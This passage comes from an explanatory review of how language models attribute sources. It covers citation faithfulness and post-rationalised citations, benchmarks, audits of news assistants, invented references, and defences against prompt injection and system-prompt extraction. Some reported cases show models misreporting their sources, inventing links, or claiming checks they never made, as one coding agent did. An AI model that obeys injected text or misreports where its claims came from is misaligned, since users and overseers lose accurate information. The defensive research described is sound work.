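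This result doesn't establish that the models knew which source they had used. The stored activations may record only that a relevant document was available when the model answered. A model that saw the document, ignored it and answered from memory might then claim to have read the answer. The result also suggests that a harness could cause errors by deleting a document and then rerunning the model on the shortened conversation. The model would recompute its activations without the document and probably report that it answered from its own knowledge.

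The test proposed earlier could settle this question. It would switch the source a model uses when the document and the model's memory agree, then ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues edited activations while the model was answering and made it switch sources in 51 to 85 percent of cases in which the document and memory conflicted. But edits in the same direction also changed the model's report of its source when made after the answer was complete, so a changed report might show only that the edit altered what the model says about its source. The test needs an edit that changes which source the model uses but doesn't change the report when made after the answer is complete. If neither the report nor a probe then showed the switch, the activations might record only which sources were available.

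Outsiders can't edit the activations of commercial models, but they can test whether a model judges where an answer came from by what seems plausible. They could invent a fact that sounds like common knowledge, such as the colour of a fictional town's buses, and put it in a document. They would also ask, alongside an irrelevant document, about facts that the model reliably knows but that sound as if one would have to look them up. Only one source can supply each answer, so the model's report of where it got the answer can be marked right or wrong. The document should be long and the answer reworded, so that the model can't just look for a matching phrase. A model that judges by plausibility would say that it already knew the colour of the buses and that it had read the facts it remembered from training.

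## Whether a cited source supports the claim and produced it

A citation in an AI answer suggests to readers that the cited page supports the sentence before it and that the model got the sentence from that page. The page can support the sentence even if the model did not get it from there.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate how a cited source can support an answer without having produced it. A model is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents, one that names Berlin as the capital and one about Berlin's nightlife. It answers "Berlin" and cites the first. That document supports the answer, but the model may have known the answer from training and then picked a document that agreed with it. Readers would see the same text and citation either way.

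Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, a citation must be correct and the document must also have helped produce the statement. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then finds a document to cite. Conversely, a model can misread a document, make a false statement and cite the document for it. That citation shows where the statement came from, even though the document doesn't support it.

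How a model arrived at an answer may not matter to someone who only wants to check a fact, but it matters more when the answer should depend on the evidence. Suppose a doctor supplies the latest guideline on a drug and asks for the recommended dose. If the model answers from memory and cites the guideline, the citation will be correct as long as the guideline agrees with what the model learned. Once the recommended dose changes, a model that still answered from memory would give the old dose and cite the new guideline.

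### Measuring support

Researchers began with the question of support. In 2021, Rashkin and colleagues proposed a standard for human judges, who decide whether a statement holds according to an identified source. ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues released in 2023, replaced the judges with a classifier that tests whether one text implies another. Evaluations of this kind usually report two scores:

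citation recall = statements that their citations support / all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

Take an invented answer about a museum, with five statements and four citations.

| Statement | Documents cited | Documents that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931 | A | A |
| It owns 40,000 objects | B, C | B, C |
| Entry is free | D | None |
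| It closes on Mondays | None | None |
| Its architect was Swiss | None | None |

Two of the five statements have support, so recall is 40 percent. Three of the four citations support their statement, so precision is 75 percent. If the model dropped the citation to D, precision would rise to 100 percent and recall would stay at 40 percent.

High precision can also come from unnecessary citations. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The response cited several documents for the book's title and for the fact that it is a novel, but none for the answer itself, "three months".

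Neither score measures whether the model used the documents, so both would be unchanged if the model had already known the museum's opening date.

### Right answers tied to the wrong passage

Recent models still often cite the wrong part of a long document. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tests 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging about 41 pages each. The model sees the pages as images and must give, along with its answer, the coordinates of a box around each paragraph, table or figure it cites.

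To establish which evidence a question requires, the researchers hid one element at a time from a strong model. If the model could no longer answer correctly, they counted that element as crucial. A response passes the benchmark's strict test only if

answer ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

Another model grades the answer and the relevance of the cited regions from 0 to 5. Recall here is the share of crucial evidence elements that the model's boxes match, unlike citation recall, which is a share of statements. A box matches if it overlaps the right box by at least half of the total area the two cover.

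| Model | Average answer grade (out of 100) | Crucial evidence found | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 45.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 11.3% | 22.5% |

The first column is an average grade, not the share of right answers, so the gap between it and the last column isn't an exact rate of misattribution. But although GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus answered about equally well, GPT-5.4 passed more than three times as often. In the researchers' breakdown, slightly misplaced boxes accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of failures. Citations of the wrong page or the wrong element accounted for 35 to 52 percent, and in the remaining failures the answer itself was wrong.

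Post-rationalisation is probably not the main cause either. Ma and colleagues discarded every question that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the documents, so a model that answered correctly but cited the wrong passage had usually found the right one. The filter is imperfect, because other models may have been able to answer some of the remaining questions without the documents. Still, these errors look like failures to cite a passage that the model had found.

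At least some of these citation failures come from the format in which models have to report their evidence. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, gave 719 of the questions to six open models and let them quote their evidence instead of giving coordinates. Separate software then matched each quote to a region of a page. Between 82 and 97 percent of the models' right answers had inadequate citations when they had to give coordinates, compared with 39 to 65 percent when they could quote. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-30B, gave usable coordinates in only a third of its responses, and in many of the others it described the location in words, such as a page number or the name of a table.

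Liu and colleagues also had the software search for evidence using only the question and the model's finished answer, without any quotes. For three of the six models, this search found more of the crucial evidence than the quotes did, and for the other three it came within about 4 points. A search with no information about what the model read can therefore produce citations about as good as the model's own, so we can learn little about a citation's origin from its quality. The software also returns a region for every quote, even an invented one.

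### Removing parts of the context

To find out what an answer depends on, researchers can remove parts of the context and see what changes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a general method. They split the context into sentences and keep the model's original answer fixed. They then delete a random selection of sentences, with an even chance for each one, and compute how probable the original answer is given the rest. After repeating this a few dozen times, they fit a linear model:

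log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of the original answer, and *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is still in the context and 0 if it isn't. The weight *wᵢ* is that sentence's score. The left side is the log odds of the answer, which suits a linear model better than the probability does because it has no upper or lower limit.

Suppose a model names a town's new mayor. Sentence A announces her election and sentence B mentions her in passing.

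| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 2 |
| A only | 73% | 1 |
| B only | 12% | −2 |
| Neither | 5% | −3 |

Deleting A lowers the log odds by 4 and deleting B lowers them by 1, so the scores are 4 and 1, and *b* is −3. Real contexts are longer, but most statements depend on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use Lasso, a fitting method that sets most of the weights to zero. In one of their examples, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

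Random deletion also handles repetition better than deleting one sentence at a time. If two sentences both contain the answer, removing either one alone changes little, but random deletion removes both a quarter of the time.

ContextCite and a test of support can give opposite results for the same passage. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, ContextCite gives that sentence a high score, even though the sentence doesn't support the statement. This makes ContextCite useful for finding errors, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that a model became much better at checking its own statements when it was given the sentences ContextCite picked out.

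When a model answers from training, deleting sentences from the document barely changes the probability of the answer, so every score is close to zero. But the scores are also close to zero when the model read the answer in the document but could have remembered it, so the scores can't be used to tell the two cases apart. The method also requires the probability of a given answer, which many commercial services don't provide.

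### Citations added after the fact

Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for documents that support it, so no test is needed to show that those documents didn't produce the answer. Other systems produce the answer and the citations together, and users have to assume that the cited documents influenced the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls this assumption critical and unverified.

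Wallat and colleagues tested whether a cited document had produced the claim. They gave real search-engine questions to Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support any claim, so a model that cites the documents it drew its claims from should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered document 12 percent of the time when it was a random one, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

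Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that these figures lack a baseline, since a model may cite the altered document again whether or not anyone has added a phrase to it. They repeated the test with a control on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. When they planted words in a document that the answer already cited elsewhere, the new answer cited that document 79 to 90 percent of the time. The planted words did not raise this rate, which was 100 percent without them because the researchers had chosen documents that the answer cited.

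The cleanest version of the test alters relevant documents that the model had not cited for the claim, so the baseline is zero. The model switched its citation to the altered document for 145 of 1,123 claims (13 percent) on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3 percent of claims on a set of web pages. In one case, it had said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited the article about Ledger. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its context. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding right answers did no better.

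Khan and Bhuyan's 13 percent is much lower than the 57 percent in the original test by Wallat and colleagues, but the two studies used different models. Wallat and colleagues also looked only at answers that repeated the planted phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim.

The test shows that small overlaps in wording can redirect a citation, but it doesn't quite establish Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. A model could read the answer in the right document and still fail because it chose the citation by matching words. A model that answers from memory would pass if it is good at finding the document that supports the answer. Neither this test nor ContextCite measures how often models answer from memory and add a citation later.

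### When the label says a person wrote it

If a model chooses its citations partly by surface features, other details irrelevant to the answer may also influence the choice. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) tested whether it matters if the author is a human or a language model. Three older models (the March 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) answered questions from a set of documents in which only one contained the answer. Each document had a version written by a person and a version that Llama 3 had reworded without changing the content. A label, sometimes false, attributed each document to a human or a language model.

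bias = average of (citation score when the relevant document has the human label − score when it has the model label)

The irrelevant documents always carried the opposite label. A bias of zero would mean that the labels made no difference.

All three models cited the relevant document more reliably when the label attributed it to a person, regardless of who had written it. Precision, the share of cited documents that were relevant, was 5 to 6 points higher with the human label for GPT-4, 8 to 11 for Mistral and 12 to 16 for Llama.

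The labels had far less effect on the answers. On one set of questions with relevant documents written by people, Mistral's precision was 53.4 percent with the human label and 44.0 percent with the model label, but it answered correctly 77.4 and 77.2 percent of the time. This is some of the better evidence that models choose answers and citations through partly separate processes. It also fits the view that models assign sources by plausibility, since a human author may seem more credible. In earlier experiments, models favoured credible sources when two documents disagreed, but here the documents did not disagree, and only one had the answer.

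### Tests of news assistants

People outside an AI company can rarely tell how a commercial assistant used a page, but they can check whether it identifies the right page. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested this with eight search assistants in February 2025. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review that March, reports the results. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every assistant an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google returned the original article among the first three results.

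The assistants gave incorrect answers to more than 60 percent of the queries. Error rates ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. It identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, even though the newspaper's owner had a licensing agreement with OpenAI.

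This is close to a pure test of source accuracy, because the assistant receives the content and only has to supply the source. It doesn't show how often assistants cite badly in ordinary use, when they choose their own pages. Some of the errors may have come from the search software. Assistants sometimes cited a copy of an article on Yahoo News or AOL, possibly because the search had returned only the copy. Some publishers block the assistants' web crawlers, so an assistant may not have been able to open the article. In that case it should have declined to answer, but every assistant except one gave wrong answers more often than it declined.

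The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC looked at more typical questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Thirty-one percent had serious problems with sources, which were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, and the EBU (2025) attributed this largely to its poor sourcing.

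The study was a larger repeat of a BBC test from earlier in 2025. Only the BBC's own results, not the broadcasters' combined results, are comparable with that test. In them, the EBU and BBC found that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent within the year. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45 and 31 percent figures in July 2026, by which time all four assistants were using newer models.

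### Facts with no source attached

Readers can check a bad citation, but when a model answers from training, it usually gives no source at all. In March 2026, Bridgman and Owen (*AI News Audit*, 2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI short descriptions of 2,267 Canadian news stories and asked what they knew, with web search turned off. For stories from before the end of a model's training, 74 percent of responses showed at least partial knowledge, and 92 percent of those mentioned no source. Accuracy fell sharply for later stories, so the knowledge almost certainly came from training.

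Nobody had asked the models for a source, so this isn't necessarily source amnesia, though it resembles it. A person can also mention some news without naming the newspaper and still remember which one it was. Bridgman and Owen's second test shows how much of this omission can be habit. They turned on web search and asked the models about 140 recent articles. The models linked to a Canadian news site in 52 percent of responses but named a Canadian outlet in the text in only 28 percent. When the researchers asked for sources, the share of responses naming one ranged from 74 percent for Grok to 97 percent for Claude.

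With web search, though, the outlet's name is in the context and the model only has to repeat it. Asking a model can't recover the source of a fact it learned in training. There may not be a single source, since a dozen newspapers, a wire service and Wikipedia may all have reported the same vote in parliament.

### Invented references and wrong authors

A model that can't look up where it learned something can still write a reference, because it was trained on a huge number of them. For a claim about sleep and memory, it can predict the names of people who study sleep, a title that fits the claim, a likely journal and a reasonable year. This is source guessing, done one part at a time. If the model gets each of those four parts right 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole reference will be right only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). Many of the wrong references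 will combine real researchers with a paper that doesn't exist.

Web addresses are especially easy to get wrong because one incorrect character can break them. Many news sites also build addresses from the date and headline, a pattern that a model can imitate for a page it has never seen. In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages, and more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken addresses. Grok often made up the address even when it had identified the article correctly. These rates are from February 2025 and apply to links, so they are weak evidence of how often today's models invent scholarly papers.

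Wallat and colleagues note that references to nonexistent documents are fairly easy to spot. A reader who looks for the document won't find it. Crediting a real text to the wrong real author is harder to notice. Researchers have measured how often this happens, but only in older open models. Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, split ten popular free e-books from Project Gutenberg into 400-word passages and asked three models who wrote each passage. The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, was right 72.4 percent of the time on average.

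Adewumi and colleagues also scored false attribution from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst. Mixtral averaged 0.263, but the score was high for three books and reached 0.87. The score has a nearly perfect negative correlation with accuracy (−0.9996), probably because the two measure almost the same thing, though Adewumi and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the score works. If the score is roughly the share of passages credited to the wrong author, it and accuracy add up to 98.7 percent. That leaves about 1 percent for replies that named no author, so Mixtral would have guessed almost every time it couldn't identify the author.

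Accuracy was higher for books whose titles appear more often on Wikipedia, but download counts did not predict it. This makes sense because a passage from the middle of a novel seldom has the author's name near it, so a model depends on other texts to connect the two.

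## What reduces misattribution

Each of the three views suggests a remedy. If models go by style and plausibility, developers should mark the source more strongly. If models register the source but misreport it, developers could read the internal signal or give it more influence. If the software loses the source, developers should fix the software. When a remedy works, that supports the view behind it, but often only weakly, because researchers have mostly tested whether a model obeys the wrong source rather than whether it can name the right one.

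### Training on swapped content

One way to stop a model from relying on what a source usually says is to train it on examples where doing so gives the wrong answer. A2R's training used this method with voices, and Wang and colleagues used it with system and user messages. They compared a copy of Llama 3 8B trained on about 2,300 ordinary examples with a copy also trained on examples that swapped the contents of the two messages.

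A third copy got the original examples with changed token positions. Models use a number for each token's place in the text, and in this version the numbers for the user's message began 512 places later than normal. The position number of every token in the message therefore gave some indication of its role.

In the test, the model guarded a password while receiving user messages meant to make it reveal its system prompt (extraction) or grant access (hijacking). The table shows how often it resisted.

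| Attack | Original model | Original examples | Original examples, position gap | Swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction (Gandalf Summarization) | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Extraction (Gandalf Ignore) | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Extraction (TensorTrust) | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| Hijacking (TensorTrust) | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |

Training on the swapped examples helped most on the hardest attacks, as expected if the model had been judging roles by their usual content. But after this training, the model treated whatever came nearest the beginning as the instruction. The position gap reduced this problem too, in both Llama and Gemma 2 9B. Tuning the special tokens between messages made almost no difference (35 percent on TensorTrust extraction, compared with 33 percent without it), which suggests that marking roles works better when every token is marked.

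Accuracy on ordinary password checks fell slightly, from 98 percent to 96 or 97. However, the method separates only two roles, so it can't help a model tell apart five people whose emails a user has pasted into one message.

### Marking every token

A model first converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. The word "delete" normally has the same embedding whether it comes from the user or a web page, so the model has to work out the source from the surrounding text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a vector that depends only on the source:

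input = embedding of the token + embedding of its source

The software labels text by its source, which can be the system, the user, outside data or the model's own output. During fine-tuning, the model learns a vector for each of these four sources.

The method made Llama 2 13B more resistant to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or email, hoping a model will obey it. After fine-tuning on ordinary data, the model resisted 66 percent of these attacks with the source vectors and 51 percent without them. The gain was largest for attacks in which the outside text contains a fake reply to the user's request, followed by a new request. Resistance to these rose from 7 percent with special separator tokens to 40 percent with the source vectors.

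When the training data included attacks, separators alone stopped 99 percent of familiar ones. The vectors helped mainly against attacks in new positions, where they raised the share stopped from 83 to 90 percent. General usefulness barely changed. Wu and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations on models with 8 or 13 billion parameters, and found limited protection against attackers who adapt to the method.

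*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) rotates the embeddings of data instead of adding to them. It splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees, so that (0.3, −0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.3). Instructions keep their usual embeddings. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn, but the model needs fine-tuning to handle the rotated input.

The test of separation places an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. Across six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 points, with little change in general ability. The models also obeyed fewer instructions hidden in ordinary text, 4.9 percent on average instead of 14.7. The results were less consistent for attacks by the user.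 On one set, the rotation raised the attacks' success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 66 to 78 percent.

Added source vectors gave no consistent improvement in these experiments, so their benefit may depend on the training setup. With either added vectors or rotation, a probe could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input. In later layers, the added vectors had lost most of their advantage, while the rotation kept its advantage, which may explain why the vectors did not help consistently.

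Zverev and colleagues also gave the hidden instructions unrotated embeddings and left everything else the same. The model then followed them almost twice as often, although the wording was the same, so a source mark can affect behaviour independently of style. But style still had some influence. In the rotated model, 15 percent of the tokens in hidden instructions activated an internal direction associated with instructions, compared with 5 percent of data tokens in general. Without the rotation, the figures were 39 and 12 percent.

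The software applies the rotation, so nobody can forge it by writing text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that ordinary markers can't offer this protection because they belong to the same vocabulary as the content. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the approach of Wu and colleagues with adjustments that vary from token to token.

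Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and change how much attention the model pays to each source. When a transformer processes a token, it gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights. Their design adds a term for the two tokens' sources:

score = usual score + *B*(source of this token, source of the earlier token)

*B* is strongly negative when the model's or the user's tokens attend to untrusted outside text. A value of −5, for example, would cut that text's weight relative to other text by a factor of about 150. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B followed hidden instructions.

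| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without source labels | Full design | Full design with *B* switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks like those in training | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 72.0% |
| New classification tasks | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| New maths problems | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 67.6% |

The full design also has source vectors, but the last column shows that they gave no protection by themselves. They might still be useful, because the model was trained only with *B* in place.

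Such low rates are weak evidence about attribution, because the penalty achieves them by largely preventing the model from reading outside text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it suppresses legitimate documents just as much. Their test of general ability could not detect this problem because it used ordinary requests without documents. An assistant that answers from search results would need a separate category for text it is allowed to use.

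None of these experiments asked a model who had written something. The evidence on speakers comes from older text classifiers. In *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints* (2025), RoBERTa identified the speaker of a line 40.7 percent of the time from the words alone and 70.6 percent of the time when the earlier lines were labelled with speaker tokens. This shows that having labels helps, but it doesn't show that one way of encoding them is better than another. *Leveraging Turn-taking Dynamics for Intent Recognition in Multi-party Conversations* (2026) found that speaker embeddings helped two classifiers recognise the purpose of a remark, but not a third, DeBERTa.

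### Using the internal signal

Context-aware decoding makes an answer depend more on the document by comparing the model's scores with and without it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, calculate a new score for each possible next token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

Suppose a document reports that a company has moved its head office from Paris to Lyon. A user asks where the office is, and α is 0.5.

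| | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the document | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Score without the document | 3.0 | 0 |
| Adjusted score | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Probability before the adjustment | 62% | 38% |
| Probability after the adjustment | 32% | 68% |

The document lowered the score for Paris by 1 and raised the score for Lyon by 1.5, which was not enough to change the answer. The adjustment makes each change half as large again, so Paris drops by another 0.5 and Lyon rises by another 0.75. If the document had not changed the scores, the adjustment would not change them either.

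Shi and colleagues tested the method on eight models from four families, all now old. One test used questions from Longpre and colleagues, who replaced the right answer in each passage with a different name. LLaMA 30B gave the replacement 9.6 percent of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7 percent with the adjustment (α = 1). Its accuracy on unaltered passages also rose, from 23.8 to 34.0 percent. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained on those questions, fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent accuracy on the unaltered passages.

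The test with replaced names counts a false answer as correct when the passage supports it. The 28-point gain therefore also measures harm, because the model repeated the planted errors 28 points more often. If the report about Lyon were wrong, the same arithmetic would lead the model to give the wrong answer.

In 2023, LLaMA 30B usually ignored the altered passage, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always accepted a single false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's tests. Making these newer models follow documents even more closely would seldom help. A negative α makes a model follow the document less closely, and at −1 the formula gives the answer the model would have given without the document.

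*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that context-aware decoding often can't adapt to how much attention a document deserves, and that many decoding methods add considerable computation. It describes a method by Chang and others that, like context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the document and uses the difference between the two predictions as a guide. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) cites other successors, including AdaCAD, which varies the adjustment according to the conflict between the document and the model's memory, and a 2026 method by Tao and Agrawal intended to avoid making answers worse.

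Methods that adjust more when the conflict is larger are still vulnerable to false documents. A false claim about a well-known fact conflicts strongly with what the model learned, so these methods would favor that claim the most. Establishing which source is right requires evidence other than the size of the conflict.

Context-aware decoding offers only mild support for the view that models register sources without reporting them. It shows that a document can influence a model's scores without changing its answer. But it does not test whether the model keeps a record of the source, and it would work equally well if the model kept no record and just gave documents too little weight. It also gives the user no information about where an answer came from.

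The switch that Minder and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B fits this view better because it acts directly on the model's choice of source. But to use it in a product, developers would have to know in advance which source the model should follow. They could avoid this problem by only reading the signal, using the probe of Brink and colleagues to label each answer "from the document" or "from memory". However, the probe did much worse when an irrelevant passage contained the answer, so many of the labels could be wrong. Training models to report sources better may not be enough either, because feedback in an experiment by Ranjan and colleagues removed the average bias but did not make the models better at telling sources apart.

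### Software that keeps the source

When software summarises a long conversation, the agent inherits claims it never made or checked. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case study of coding agents in this situation, describes one that wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something only the summariser had claimed. This resembles cryptomnesia, but the agent had little chance of identifying the source correctly because nothing in the summary marked the claim as someone else's.

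A different summary format separated what someone had said from what someone had verified, and included a message to reorient the agent. Agents with this format more often marked inherited claims as needing a check. The fix required no change to the model, which is consistent with the software being at fault, but a case study can't establish the size of the effect.

Later processing also has to preserve source labels. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that merged similar notes and rebuilt each note's details from a fixed list of fields, so it silently dropped any information about origin that was not on the list, including the count of how much support a note had. The developers now test whether merging leaves the total support unchanged.

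The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing every memory with its source type, time, author, supporting evidence and history of changes. One risk of losing these details is that a claim from an unreliable source can later be treated as if it came from a trusted one. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this risk. The benchmark changes only the source, keeping the claim and the later task the same.

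In a group, a memory system also needs to separate the person who said something from the person it is about. According to *SocialMemBench* (2026), existing systems file a remark about another member under the speaker and overwrite individual dissent with the group's consensus.

*SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stores every message word for word with its speaker, time and channel. A language model also writes notes about individuals and the group, each linked to the messages it came from. If Alice says that Bob has agreed, the note records Alice as the source and Bob as the subject. When something changes, the system adds a new note and keeps the old one.

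The table compares this system with the best of five alternatives, which include BM25 keyword search. Two different language models ran the systems.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 Flash, best alternative | DeepSeek-V4 Flash, SpeakerMem-R1 | GPT-5.6-luna, best alternative | GPT-5.6-luna, SpeakerMem-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench | 44.6% | 47.9% | 46.2% | 42.7% |
| SocialMemBench | 56.8% | 64.9% | 61.3% | 64.4% |
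| EverMemBench | 52.5% | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.0% |

SpeakerMem-R1 did better in five of six comparisons, but its advantage was much smaller with GPT-5.6-luna. Keyword search beat it on GroupMemBench, the test by Yang and colleagues. Removing either the original messages or the notes reduced accuracy on all three benchmarks, which supports keeping quotations as well as summaries. Many of the questions also require finding a fact or following a change, so these scores don't measure source accuracy separately.

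Complete records would not eliminate the errors. The SocialMemBench conversations are short enough to fit in the context window, and the two models scored only 69.4 and 71.3 percent with the full text.

A small model can write the notes if it is trained for the task. Zheng and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model partly for the accuracy of its notes about each person. The reward gave extra weight to the person recorded least accurately, so the model could not neglect people who seldom spoke. On 305 questions about conversations it had not seen, accuracy rose from 57.4 to 68.2 percent, compared with 71.5 percent when DeepSeek-V4 Flash wrote the notes.

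A voice assistant shared by several people can keep a separate memory for each of them. *AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) identifies the user by voice and then loads only that person's history. In conversations where users took turns, this raised the accuracy of matching replies to the right person from 35.7 to 61.3 percent. The system recognized the speaker correctly in all 50 trials, but the trials used only five synthetic voices, and a real household would be harder.

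*PERSIST* (2026) describes a spoken-dialogue system that stores timed remarks under voice identities that it keeps across sessions. It compares the voice in each new remark with an average of a person's earlier ones and creates a new identity if none is close enough. An early mistake could be serious, because the system would save the remark under the wrong person and shift that person's average towards the wrong voice.

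*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) provides the best evidence of how much memory software contributes to misattribution. The researchers inspected every wrong answer to a question about a source. In 6 to 9 cases per system, the model failed to use a source that was in the retrieved memory. The number of cases where the source was missing varied far more, and rose as systems compressed their memories more heavily. The differences between systems therefore came mainly from what the software had discarded. But even a model that received the complete text scored only 66.1 percent.

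Separate channels for tool results, like those in Codex, should help for similar reasons, but measurements from before and after such a change are hard to find. A separate channel won't be enough if the model ignores it, and Ye and colleagues found that models still tend to interpret text in a tool's channel according to its style.

### Sources for facts learned in training

Ordinary training doesn't record where a fact came from, so no change to the harness can recover the source of a fact stored in the weights. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa and colleagues, 2024) proposes including the source in training. Each document gets a unique identifier, which the model learns together with the text. A later stage trains the model to answer questions and give the identifier of a document that supports each answer.

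The practice questions cover only some of the documents. The researchers then ask about the others, whose identifiers the model has seen only alongside their text. To answer correctly, the model must have learned how to retrieve identifiers in general, not just memorized the sources for the practice questions. Khalifa and colleagues showed that this can work on synthetic data, which is much smaller and less repetitive than the web.

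Scale is a serious obstacle. Distinguishing a billion documents takes about 30 bits for each, so the identifiers alone would take up about 30 billion bits, and the model would also have to link each one to the right facts. Repetition is another obstacle, because when many pages report a fact, the model may name one that supports the claim but contributed little to the model's learning the fact. In Wallat and colleagues' terms, the citation would be correct but not necessarily faithful.

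*OriginBlame* (2026) instead tracks where training data came from. Before training, software usually joins documents into long files of tokens, which erases the boundaries between them. OriginBlame keeps an index that links each range of tokens to its document and authors. Developers can use the index to look up the origin of any piece of training data, but not to find out which pieces produced a particular answer.

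### Training models to cite passages

For documents in the context, developers can train a model on answers that have good citations. *LongCite* (2024) used existing language models to generate questions about long texts, along with answers that cite individual sentences. It then trained two open models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on the resulting 45,000 examples. The models learned to write an answer and its citations together. After training, they also made fewer unsupported statements and used the context more evenly.

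Models' citations had room for improvement at the time. On the benchmark released with LongCite, *SelfCite* (2025) lists citation F1, which combines recall and precision, as 65.6 for GPT-4o, 67.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 51.5 for the open Mistral Large.

*SelfCite* starts from the smaller LongCite model, which has already learned from example citations, and trains it further without any new ones. It uses the same idea as ContextCite, that deleting a passage shows how much an answer depends on it. The reward for a citation is

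log *p*(statement | cited text only) − log *p*(statement | everything except the cited text)

If a citation is good, the model should be likely to produce the statement from the cited text alone and unlikely to produce it when that text is removed. A reward can score this as the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities. If they are 80 percent and 10 percent, the reward is about 2.1. Using this reward raised the LongCite model's citation F1 by up to 5.3 points.

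The reward is closer to a test of faithfulness than a check of whether the passage supports the statement, but it fails for facts the model already knows. If the statement has a probability of 80 percent no matter which passages are removed, every citation earns a reward of zero, and training can't favour the right one. A model is also most likely to answer from memory and find a citation afterwards in these cases. LongCite's examples don't address this either, since they teach a model which sentences support an answer, not which ones it used.

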